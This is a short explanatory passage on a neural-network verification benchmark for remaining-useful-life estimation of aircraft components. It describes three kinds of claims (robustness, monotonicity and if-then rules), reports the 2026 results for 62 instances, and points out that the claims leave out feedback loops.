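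The benchmark's three networks estimate how long a mechanical component, such as a bearing, will last. They read 400 to 800 sensor values from a window of time. The claims are of three kinds:

- **Robustness:** the estimate changes little when 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 percent.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain inputs shift by 5 to 20 percent.
- **If-then rules:** the estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

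Seven tools decided all 62 instances in 2026, finding 45 claims true and 17 false. Verifiers can already produce this kind of evidence for a realistic aircraft component. But the networks only inform maintenance crews and pilots, so none of the claims involves a feedback loop. If a network steered the aircraft, the same three kinds of claims would leave out the plant, and ACAS Xu shows how much such claims can miss.
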